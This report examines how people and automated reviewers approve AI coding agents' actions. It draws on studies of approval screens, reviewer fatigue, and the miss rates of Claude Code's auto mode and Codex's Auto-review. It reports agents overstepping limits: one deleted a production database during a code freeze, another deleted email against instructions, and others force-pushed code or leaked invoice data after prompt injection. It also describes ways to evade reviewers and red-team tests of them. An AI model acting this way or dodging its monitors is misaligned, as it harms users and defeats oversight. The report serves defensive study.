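In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an AI coding company, deleted a customer's production database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, publicly reported that he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* attributes the deletion to overly broad settings that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task. The freeze prohibited changes that the agent's permissions allowed, and the database enforced only the permissions. Software that removed write access at the start of the freeze, or held every deletion for approval, would have stopped the command however the model interpreted the instruction.

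Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, had a similar experience with OpenClaw in February 2026. She wrote on X that she had told her agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete email from her inbox. She suspected that her inbox was so large that the software had condensed the conversation and lost her instruction. That explanation is plausible, but it is only her inference. Whatever the cause, an approval gate on the email tool would have held the deletions.

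Instructions of this kind are common in commercial products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent systems, using information available up to April 2026. Fifteen could pause the agent to ask a person for approval. Fourteen let people write rules for the agent, but many of those rules are plain-language text with the same weakness as OpenClaw's SOUL.md file. The survey compares relying on such text to asking the agent to promise to behave. The text helps guide ordinary work, since a model that follows it will trigger fewer refusals, but it shouldn't be the only protection for a live database.

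Moving the check into ordinary code may not be enough if the agent can reach that code. Kodathala and colleagues note that many toolkits run the approval function inside the agent's own process, where a compromised agent could supply the answer itself. An agent that can write to the chat where it expects a "yes" could do the same. It is safest to keep the stored call, the approval record and the credentials for the action on a system the agent can't modify, so that the agent can request a refund but can't issue one.

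AWS adds that the software choosing the approval tier shouldn't rely on a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent. Text hidden in an email could cause that model to mark a payment as low-risk, so the request would never reach a person.

### What the approver needs to see

Even a perfectly enforced approval requirement fails if the approver can't tell that the action is harmful. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note in one of the files leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so only someone who knows what went into the report can see the violation.

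The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. After two practice trials, each person made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, for a total of 960. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

- C0, the conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action.
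- C1 added the exact parameters of the tool call.
- C2 added the user's original restriction and a complete log of events in time order.
- C3 contained the same facts as C2 but organised them around the consequence of the action.

In the invoice example, C3 quoted the user's restriction and showed the exact transfer. Above the buttons, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It highlighted the events that supported this statement so the reviewer could inspect them. It didn't label the transfer a violation, leaving that judgement to the reviewer.

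| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests rejected | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0: short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| C1: exact parameters | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| C2: full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| C3: consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

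Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between C0 and C2, though decisions took more than twice as long. C3 differed from C2 only in how it organised the facts, and the evidence that this helped is weaker. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that C3 reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their model, ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

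The effect on wrongly rejected work was also uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 1.7 points fewer approvals of harmless work with C3 than with C2, with an interval from 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more. C3 was about five seconds faster, with an interval that only just excluded zero. The consequence statement made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 with either interface, possibly because one sentence can't explain how a file passes through several others.

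The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. An employee who sees one harmful request a month may read much less carefully.

The statements that participants saw were correct, which a real system can't guarantee. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitoring software that traces where each file's contents came from. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. The researchers warn that a wrong but confidently worded summary could make reviewers defer to the software, the problem the researchers were trying to reduce. They propose linking each claim to evidence and showing where evidence is missing. They also recommend testing whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong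 summaries.

The C3 results also allow a rough estimate of the effect of a second approver. If two people each approved 24% of harmful requests and made unrelated mistakes, both would approve only about 6%. They would also block about 26% of harmless requests, because either person could reject a request. Assuming unrelated mistakes is generous, because two people who read the same wrong summary are likely to make the same mistake. A second approver is therefore more useful with access to the underlying records.

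### Approving each action or a whole plan

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval prompts in commercial products cover a single command or tool call. This lets the reviewer see exactly what will happen next, but a request to reorganise one part of a program can produce dozens of prompts. Alternatively, the reviewer can approve a plan before the agent starts. Devin, a coding agent, asks a person to approve its plan and later to review the finished code changes.

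Approving a plan can be as precise as approving a single action if the plan lists each action. Suppose the shop has to refund 60 customers $40 each for a faulty kettle. Under its limit of $400 a day, the agent could issue ten refunds and would then need 50 separate approvals. An employee could instead approve a list of the 60 orders, with the amount for each and an expiry that evening. The software would pay each listed refund once and refuse anything else. If the plan just said "refund everyone affected", the agent would have to decide who was affected and how much to pay, and the software would have little to enforce.

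Many tasks don't allow such a list, because the agent has to discover what to do along the way. The person also approves the plan before the agent has read the files that might mislead it. In the invoice example, a plan to reconcile the accounts and send the totals would have been harmless when the person approved it. Plan approval therefore works best for predictable actions of moderate impact. The software should still hold high-impact actions for approval once their exact parameters are known, and require a new approval for any action outside the plan.

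## How well people review approval requests

Across several studies from 2026, the share of harmful requests that people approved ranged from about a quarter to more than four fifths.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

The highest figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode.

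People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only 6 that it allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
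| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. People blocked only 6 of those 116 commands, so they would have been a poor backup.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which a reviewer's attention declines with each further request. Some of the drop could instead come from testers who click through prompts quickly, since they are more likely to reach the fiftieth. But fatigue can't explain why people missed about 83% of the commands early on, so showing them fewer prompts might only bring the rate back to 17%.

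The study has three limits that matter here:

- The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Someone with nothing to lose may approve a command that they would refuse on their own computer, so 13.6% may be too low for real work.
- The testers knew that someone was evaluating them. People usually take more care when watched, which would make 13.6% too high. The effect may have been small, because they didn't know which behaviour mattered and may have put their effort into the coding.
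- Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The vendor recorded the answers, but the comparison still depends on which commands count as "clearly dangerous". A set that suited the automated reviewer would widen the gap.

The first two limits have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is stronger. The third mostly affects the automated reviewer's 89%. None of them seems likely to turn people's 13.6% into a good result, so the finding that people missed most of the dangerous commands is more certain than the size of the gap between them and the automated reviewer. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. The 89% therefore means little without the automated reviewer's false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks.

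### Why other experiments found better reviewing

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a much better result from people outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated day in which an agent handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, taking about eight seconds per prompt.

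| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the approval screen |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The obvious explanation is that bad actions were rarer in Anthropic's test, where testers saw only one bad command among routine ones. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas readers have to work out what a shell command will do. The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these effects. Anthropic's setup is the closest match for a coding agent that rarely does anything harmful.

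Yan's results also give reason to doubt that fewer prompts lead to better review. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, and Yan assigned some of this group's members later without randomisation. Still, designers shouldn't assume that people who get fewer prompts will review each one more carefully.

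### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many users click through without thinking. That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts were for harmful actions, a perfect reviewer would reject those 10 and approve 99%. A reviewer who rejected 30 prompts at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would catch fewer than one of the 10 harmful actions on average. Judging reviewers requires knowing which requests were harmful, which is why planted commands are useful.

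Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission prompts that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject. People may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they will reject about 39% of plans without reading any more carefully. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that even careful plan review can't catch an error in the details of a later tool call.

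The data on people who avoid prompts altogether is more worrying:

- 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.
- 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands as of June 2026, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

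Many of those rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of active users who have effectively turned off approval for shell commands is nearly half on the first reading and about a quarter on the second.

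Bypassing prompts can be reasonable if the agent runs in an isolated environment containing nothing valuable, and these figures don't separate such sessions from the rest. Users may also supervise in other ways. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to about 9% of work steps. Experienced users apparently let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. That works for reversible mistakes, but stopping an agent after it has deleted a database doesn't help.

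### What users report about their own reviewing

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

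Skimming can be a sensible way to ration attention, since nobody needs to study a command that lists the files in a folder. In the same survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. However, this approach depends on noticing that a request is unusual. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to notice a command that was clearly dangerous, so people may overestimate how reliably they check more closely when it matters.

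*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found little sign that those who review code carefully are also more careful with approval requests. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Even for reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% often approved without looking closely. Code review may not catch such an action, because a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

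Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review requests more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more freely. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types of action. These survey associations don't show that awareness makes people careless, but they make it doubtful that a training session about past incidents would fix the problem.

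Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to sensitive files or personal data, or changes to production settings. Inspecting the changes may help, or careful developers may simply be more likely to do it.

Another possible cause of bad approvals is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output more than the evidence justifies. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first request. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it. The experiment tested how people judge finished work, so it is weaker evidence about permission prompts, but a plausible command could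 mislead a reviewer in the same way.

Attackers could exploit both weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that would wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### When agents damage people's files

Unlike experiments, public reports can show how failed reviews contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 such reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw that hadn't yet caused damage. The researchers labelled the causes with help from an AI agent and checked its work by hand.

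A report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports, for example by pursuing the wrong goal, and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed to 218. User review contributed to 105, for two different reasons.

In 80 reports, the agent acted under automatic approval. Some users turn on a setting, often called "YOLO mode", that lets the agent act without asking, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. A clearer approval screen wouldn't have helped these users at that moment, because they didn't see one.

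In 31 reports, the approval prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. In another report, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex responded with a dense shell script and offered to stop asking for approval of the editing command it used, which can rewrite other files too. Even a fresh and attentive reviewer would struggle with these prompts. The two counts add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both problems.

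These numbers don't measure how often review fails. People post about an agent erasing their files but rarely about a prompt that worked, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for the 290 reports. The study is more useful for choosing a remedy. Users who approve automatically need fewer prompts or protection that works without them, while an uninformative prompt needs to show the action's effects. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that does some of both. It holds back the agent's changes until the user has seen which files they affect, and it asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

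### Attention as a limited supply

If each review uses up some attention, asking about a harmless action makes the next dangerous one harder to catch. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this idea. Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or blocked, and deliberately included many hard cases. A language model scored the risk of most of the ambiguous actions. Any action above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

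The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity, C. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. For *n* reviews so far, the catch rate is:

catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one exhausts the reviewer. The safest setting lies between these extremes:

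| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could use the same effect by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that sent only 26% resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

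Turan did not observe this fatigue in people. The conclusion that reviewing everything is worse follows from the assumed formula, as Turan acknowledges. The formula also doesn't let the reviewer recover after a break, and it assumes the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. The model gives a good reason to consider the fatigue that each prompt adds, but its 64% figure is not a sound target.

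Turan also measured how far reviewers agree on what is risky, using Fleiss' kappa. This statistic takes the agreement between reviewers and corrects it for the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, if chance alone would produce 50% agreement and the reviewers agree 76% of the time, kappa is 0.26 ÷ 0.5, or 0.52. Turan found a kappa of 0.52 on the 125 actions, which usually counts as moderate agreement.

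The three reviewers, however, were language models rather than people. They played a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer, so some disagreement was built into their roles. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. In Yan's study, three human raters agreed much more closely (a kappa of 0.89) on a different task, labelling 120 tools by how sensitive the tools' data is and whether the tools affect anyone besides the user. It may be easier to agree on what a tool does than on whether its risk is acceptable. If so, an organisation should decide how much risk it accepts before requests arrive, so that the outcome doesn't depend on which reviewer gets the request.

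### How many reviewers a company would need

Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour. People review a tenth of the calls and spend two minutes on each. All these figures are assumptions.

1. The agents make 50 × 20 = 1,000 calls an hour.
2. A tenth of them, or 100 calls, need a person.
3. At two minutes each, they take 200 minutes of work.
4. Each reviewer has 60 minutes in an hour, so the company needs 200 ÷ 60, or about 3.3 full-time reviewers.

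This is a minimum, because it assumes that reviewers never take a break and that requests arrive evenly. If reviewers spend 80% of their time on requests, the company needs 4.2 on duty. Standing loops also run at night, and covering all 168 hours of the week would take 14 people working 40 hours each, even without breaks.

The company could save money by reviewing faster. At the 16 seconds per request that Hossain and colleagues measured for the shortest description, one person could handle all 100 requests in under half an hour. But volunteers approved most of the harmful requests when shown that description.

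Slower review doesn't guarantee attention, either. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request reaches 50 in an hour and forty minutes, and by that point Anthropic's testers were blocking only about 5%. Dedicated reviewers may stay more attentive than testers in the middle of a coding task, but they would go long stretches without seeing a harmful request. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, each reviewer would see one about every 33 working hours.

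The number of reviewers depends heavily on how many calls reach them:

| Share of calls sent to people | Requests an hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 100 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.3 |

If 1% of 1,000 calls an hour required approval, one employee could review every request and still have most of the day for other work. Something else would have to decide the other 990 calls, and the employee would never see any harmful action it allowed.

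## Letting a second model review routine actions

Claude Code and Codex can both send such calls to an automated reviewer. Anthropic and OpenAI have described how their reviewers work and how often they make mistakes, but nearly all the numbers come from these two companies, which sell the products.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Many actions in Claude Code's auto mode never reach the reviewer. In March 2026, Anthropic described this order:

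1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps a history of the code.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the computer. The filter is a language model that answers with a single yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
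4. If the filter objects, the same model reads the same material again and reasons through the case before it decides. This slower review can overturn the block.

Only flagged actions get the slower review, so most actions are checked quickly. But if the fast filter wrongly allows an action, that action gets no further review.

Auto mode suspends the very broad rules that many users have written, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. In its newer documentation, Anthropic also excludes certain files from the review exemption for project edits, including Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that run when a shell starts.

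The reviewer follows a written policy with more than twenty default rules on what to block. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and interfering with other people's work. One rule, directly relevant to standing loops, blocks the agent from launching another autonomous agent that has neither human approval nor a sandbox.

### What the reviewer reads

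The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for instance by falsely stating that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes the output of tools, where an attacker's instructions are most likely to appear. If a web page instructs the agent to send a password file to a strange address, the reviewer doesn't receive the page and only has to detect that the user didn't ask for the transfer.

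Anthropic tested two alternatives. When the reviewer was also shown the explanations and outputs, it did worse on overeager actions. When it was shown only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see the request.

Because the reviewer doesn't see tool output, it can't tell whether an agent cancelling "job abc123" got that ID from a database or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by having the software collect specific facts itself. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and gives the reviewer the result.

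The agent still reads the tool output, so a separate scanner checks that output for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. An attack then has to get past the scanner, mislead the agent and produce an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that never saw the attacker's text.

### How often it is wrong

Anthropic measured the reviewer's mistakes on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Kind of mistake | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
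|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower review removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it deserves the most weight because the cases were real. It is also the least precise figure, since nine misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%, by a standard statistical calculation.

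The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They don't include harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to recognise. The reviewer tested ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By November 2026 the default was Sonnet 5, which may have different error rates.

### A worked example with 10,000 actions

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the reviewer makes mistakes at the rates Anthropic measured for overeager actions and ordinary traffic.

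| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped, out of 10 | About 9 | About 8 |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | About 849 | About 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | About 1% | About 17% |

The slower review lets through roughly one more dangerous action but stops about 800 fewer harmless ones. This is worthwhile if people would otherwise get so irritated that they switch the product off.

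Even with both stages, about five in six blocks fall on harmless actions. The reviewer wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250, but harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. A user who looks into a few blocks will probably find only harmless actions, and may start to override blocks without much thought.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and takes this as a sign that the reviewer is useful. That figure alone doesn't show whether the reviewer stopped anything dangerous, because at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

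The company with 50 agents would reach 10,000 calls in ten hours. If its agents ran all week with the same share of dangerous actions and no other protection, the reviewer would miss about 29 dangerous actions.

### Mistaking a related request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes waiting for review). The agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code and can erase a colleague's work. The reviewer correctly identifies the force-push as destructive but allows it because the user asked for a clean-up, even though the user never agreed to overwrite anything. The reviewer makes a similar mistake when it treats the user's earlier approval of one such action as permission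 for the next.

Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every wording it tried did more harm than good. The difficulty is understandable, because people routinely leave out steps when they describe a task. A reviewer that required every step to be mentioned explicitly would block a lot of legitimate work.

The written policy is stricter than the reviewer's actual behaviour. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval should name the action and what makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. Users can state exactly what they want changed or deleted, and can set limits such as "don't push", which the reviewer treats as a reason to block. Such a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit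 that must hold.

### What happens after a block

After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach, so most mistaken blocks lead to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user decides on the next action, and auto mode resumes if the user approves it.

Random mistakes should rarely trigger these limits. If false blocks were independent and occurred 0.4% of the time, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions before being blocked twenty times, and would almost never be blocked three times in a row. Reaching a limit more likely means that the reviewer lacks some fact about the company's systems or that the agent keeps pursuing a result it shouldn't, and a person needs to look at either problem.

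In March 2026, Claude Code ended any unattended run that reached either limit. Anthropic has since changed this, and its late November documentation says that Claude Code refuses the blocked action but lets the agent continue. A series of mistaken blocks no longer ends a long job, but an agent that persistently attempts harmful actions can now keep trying. Because the reviewer misses some dangerous actions, each new attempt is another chance for one to get through. Developers who want the old behaviour could have Claude Code report each refusal to their own program, which could count the refusals and end the run.

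Claude Code fails closed when the reviewer gives no answer. If the check times out or returns something unreadable, the action doesn't run.

### Actions the reviewer may never approve

Users can override some blocks by explicitly asking for the action, but not the ones Anthropic calls "hard denies". The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service, and organisations can add their own. A user who needs to make such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

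A hard deny is still a written instruction to a language model. It tells the reviewer to block a leak even if the user consented, but the reviewer must first recognise the leak, and in the March tests it missed 5.7% of the synthetic ones. For actions that must never run, Anthropic therefore recommends deny rules that ordinary software enforces before the reviewer is involved. Rules that require confirmation also still apply in auto mode.

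Anthropic has taken one class of decision away from the reviewer. In September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the reviewer could still approve a command to delete the user's entire home folder. By late November, Claude Code in the terminal by default asked a person about any such command it recognised, and refused the command if nobody answered within two minutes. This is a sensible use of a person's time because the command is rare, its effect is severe, and the user can understand the question at a glance.

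### Evidence from real use and outside tests

The comparison between 1,053 paid testers and the reviewer used staged commands. To study real work, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

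These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety software flags. Suppose, for illustration, that people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and that 63 in each contained serious harm. If the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though neither mode was safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had or what share the software flagged, which would settle the matter.

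Users also choose their mode, and someone working on a live database may prefer manual approval because the work is dangerous. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, which is mildly encouraging, but users' choice of mode could also produce that pattern.

An outside test gives better evidence that the reviewer improved. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, describes a pilot in which it tested auto mode and developed its methods for testing such reviewers. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment. Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

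The improved reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure probably makes the reviewer look somewhat better than it is, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement was general. Anthropic acknowledges that neither rate applies to ordinary work, because the testers built the attacks to find weaknesses.

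Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an independent test with a much less favourable result. In 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running software systems, auto mode failed to stop 81% of the unsafe actions. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the test concentrated on cases of unclear permission, where the reviewer is known to be weak. The test also counted actions that the reviewer never received. According to Machine Heart, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits that auto mode allows without review.

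That finding affects where to use auto mode. Letting project edits through is reasonable when someone will inspect the code before it takes effect. In a folder where saving a file immediately changes a live system, nobody can inspect the edit first, so it should need approval like any other high-impact action.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer for Codex in April 2026. The agent can act inside its sandbox without review, but when it needs to go outside, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow the action.

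*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people were interrupted 3 times rather than the 720 that manual approval would have required.

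| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools and most project edits | Whatever the sandbox allows |
| Material for the reviewer | User's messages and tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool outputs |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
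| At the limit | Asks a person, or continues with the action refused if nobody is there | Ends the turn |

The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and tool output, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. This should help with the "job abc123" problem, but it also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker or the agent wrote. Anthropic's test results supported withholding this material, but the tests covered only Anthropic's reviewer.

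A user can overrule a denial in Codex, and the approval is suitably limited to one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code or steal data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when injections that attempted destructive deletions or data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. They may be right, but this leaves the developers to judge which of their own reviewer's misses count.

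The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved, so it rarely interrupts work. But users approve nearly everything, so their approval is weak evidence that the 0.9% it blocked were harmless. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

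### A comparison that Anthropic paid for

The only direct comparison of the two products is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions available on 17 July 2026.

| Attacks that succeeded | With the automated reviewer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
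| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

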